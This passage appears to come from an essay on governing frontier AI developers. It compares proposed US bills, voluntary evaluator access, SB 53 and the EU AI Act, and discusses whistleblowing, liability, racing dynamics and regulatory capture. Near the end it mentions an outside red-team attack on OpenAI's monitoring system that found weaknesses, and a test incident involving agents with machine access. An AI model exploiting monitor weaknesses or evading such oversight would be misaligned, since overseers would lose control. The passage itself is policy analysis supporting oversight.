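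Members of the US Congress have made three proposals that would create a comparable power in the Commerce Department. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that all three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, as revised, sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, could limit how fast AI abilities grow. It would also place government evaluators inside the companies, which would make Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors somewhat more apt. None of the three was law in early December 2026, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

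| Measure | Who can stop a release? | Who sees the evidence? | Who may publish it? | Who pays for harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Not INPO; the NRC can close a plant | INPO and the plant's owners | INPO keeps its findings private | All reactor owners share the cost, up to a legal cap |
| METR at Anthropic | The company | Six METR staff | METR, after redactions | No change |
| OpenAI's assessors | The company or its board committee | Four groups, within agreed limits | The groups, after redactions and possible delay | No change |
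| White House accord | The company | An auditor the company hires | Not settled | No change |
| SB 53 | The company | The state sees summaries and incident reports | The company, which can redact | No change, apart from fines |
| EU AI Act | The Commission can have a model withdrawn | The Commission, on demand | The Commission, within confidentiality rules | No change, apart from fines |
| Bills in Congress | The Commerce Department | Government evaluators | Depends on the final text | Developers, under the SAFE AI Act, for models' unintended acts |

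The voluntary measures greatly widen access to the evidence but barely change who pays for other people's losses. This is roughly what Perrow would have predicted of measures that companies design for themselves, since letting in six evaluators costs much less than accepting liability for those losses.

### Protecting people who speak up

Even a regulator with wide powers needs to find out about problems before it can act on them, and at Millstone it took an engineer to make the refueling problem public. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers able to act on the report. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously within the company, and must pass their reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter.

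The quarterly report could matter because it would leave a record of which warnings reached the top of a company. This is rarely clear otherwise, as with the message board at OpenAI. The report would not make executives act on the warnings, as the Northeast Utilities case shows, but it would make it harder for them to claim ignorance.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who finds a problem may have to rely on general employment law. It also doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI told him it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. If companies rely on evaluators as a check, the law should protect employees who talk to them.

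### Making the company pay

In the earlier invented example, a maintenance cut that saved a company $20 million a year was profitable only because other people bore most of the cost of a possible disaster. If the law made the company pay for all of it, without requiring proof that its executives were wicked, the added risk would cost it $30 million a year, and a company that understood the danger would not make the cut.

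The SAFE AI Act's liability for models' unintended acts against third parties would move in this direction. Under such a rule, Hugging Face could have claimed compensation from OpenAI instead of asking it for help. The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and do not require an injured person to prove negligence. But only individuals can claim under them, so they would not have helped Hugging Face.

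Liability works badly when the damage is greater than the company can pay. If the company in the example were worth only $500 million, it could lose no more than that, whatever a court awarded. An extra half-percent annual chance of disaster would then cost it at most $2.5 million a year, and cutting maintenance would be profitable again. The usual remedy is compulsory insurance, because an insurer that expected to pay for the damage would charge about $30 million a year for the extra risk or insist on the maintenance. But insurers don't always behave like this. The reinsurer in Perrow's story cut its inspectors while it made money from currencies.

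The Price-Anderson Act addresses the problem in the American nuclear industry by making the owners of all the reactors share the cost, up to a cap, if one has a serious accident. This gives Rees's "hostages" a financial reason to watch each other. A similar fund for AI developers would give the careful ones a reason to object to a reckless competitor, although the cap would still leave the public to bear the worst losses.

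Changing executives' pay influences the people who decide more directly. After 2008, regulators in several countries made banks hold back part of senior bankers' bonuses for years, so that the bankers could lose the money if their decisions turned out badly. This might have mattered at Bear Stearns and Lehman, whose executives had taken out hundreds of millions before the firms collapsed. Delaying bonuses is less useful against rare disasters. If the manager in the example had to wait ten years for a bonus, there would still be a 95 percent chance that the maintenance cut caused no disaster in that time.

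Holding back pay would work better if its release also depended on something outsiders can check every year, such as whether the company had fixed the faults its evaluators found. Even then, it would only influence executives who work for the pay, and Altman and Anthropic's founders may not. A bonus rule would have more effect on the managers below them, who decide how much time and computing power a test gets.

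### Would smaller companies be safer?

Perrow's main remedy was to make the targets smaller, including companies. In his 2011 article on Fukushima, he blamed "high concentrations of energy, economic power, and political power" and asked whether some systems have so much potential for catastrophe that nobody should be allowed to build them.

Part of this applies quite well to AI. A test that gives 50 agents access to a few machines can do less damage than one that gives 1,200 agents the same access, and a company can cut such access without giving up its most capable model. Separating companies' roles would also reduce concentration, without breaking companies up or adding developers. Google, for example, sells computing capacity to Anthropic, owns a large stake in it and competes with it.

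Breaking up AI developers is a much more doubtful measure. Storing forty tons of methyl isocyanate in equal amounts at ten distant sites limits any single leak to four tons, but each successor to an AI company could take a complete copy of its model. Suppose that any developer with such a model has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe. With five independent developers, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 4.9 percent. This calculation ignores the possibility that the smaller companies could not afford to train the next model, which would reduce the risk unless richer competitors elsewhere carried on.

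More developers could also mean more racing. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build a very powerful AI first, each of which can move faster by giving up safety. Adding teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Anthropic's argument for dropping its pause was an informal version of this reasoning. The model assumes that winning is worth a great deal and that nobody can enforce an agreement. Evaluators could make enforcement easier. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable, and placing them is easier when there are fewer companies.

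Armstrong and his colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's abilities. This weakens the case for publishing all the evidence and gives some support to Anthropic's reason for its redactions, which is that the information could speed up other developers. It does not justify withholding evidence about whether safeguards work.

Perrow objected to size on political as well as technical grounds, and a few very large AI companies could do to a new regulator what the nuclear industry's allies in Congress did to the NRC. The best compromise may be to accept a small number of developers and limit what they can do without permission, which would require a stronger regulator than any American law now provides.

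### The managers' reply

A defender of Reason's approach could object that outsiders know too little to be trusted with such decisions. The inspectors at Millstone watched an illegal procedure without recognizing it, and nuclear power is a much more settled technology than AI. If Cotra is right that nobody has reliable methods for measuring the risk, a government official who could block a model would have to rely largely on what the company's own researchers said. The official might block a safe model, or approve a dangerous one and thereby give the company an excuse.

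Outsiders can learn what happens inside an AI company, but mostly when the company lets them in. OpenAI showed the investigators it invited in after the Hugging Face incident far more than California's attorney general says he has obtained by subpoena. But evaluators who depend on an invitation have to stay on reasonable terms with the company. Prosecutors don't need an invitation, though the company may resist each of their requests. The government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act are meant to have inside access without depending on the company's goodwill.

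Regulators can also be captured, as Perrow argued. Understanding Society discusses who might serve as a counterweight to companies, and notes that public attention to a danger is usually brief and local while a company's interest in its profits persists. Advocacy groups and investigative journalists stay focused on a danger for longer. Altman made his promise while the break-ins were still causing alarm, and two months later the terms had narrowed. The risk of capture is a reason to give several bodies the power to investigate, rather than leave safety to the company.

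The case for focusing on management is strongest for ordinary organizational failures. A company with every outside check in the table would still be dangerous without competent safety staff. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide quickly whether to continue a strange test, and no regulator could have made that decision for them. They needed a clear rule for stopping, a working monitor and somebody senior who would answer the alert. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, which only OpenAI's own engineers could repair.

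Inspectors made workplaces safer in the California experiment, but employers and their staff had to carry out the improvements. Similarly, an outside body can insist that an AI company run tests with a monitor switched on, and can refuse to let the tests restart after an alert until someone has explained it. The company would still have to build the monitor and give the people reading its alerts enough time to do the job.
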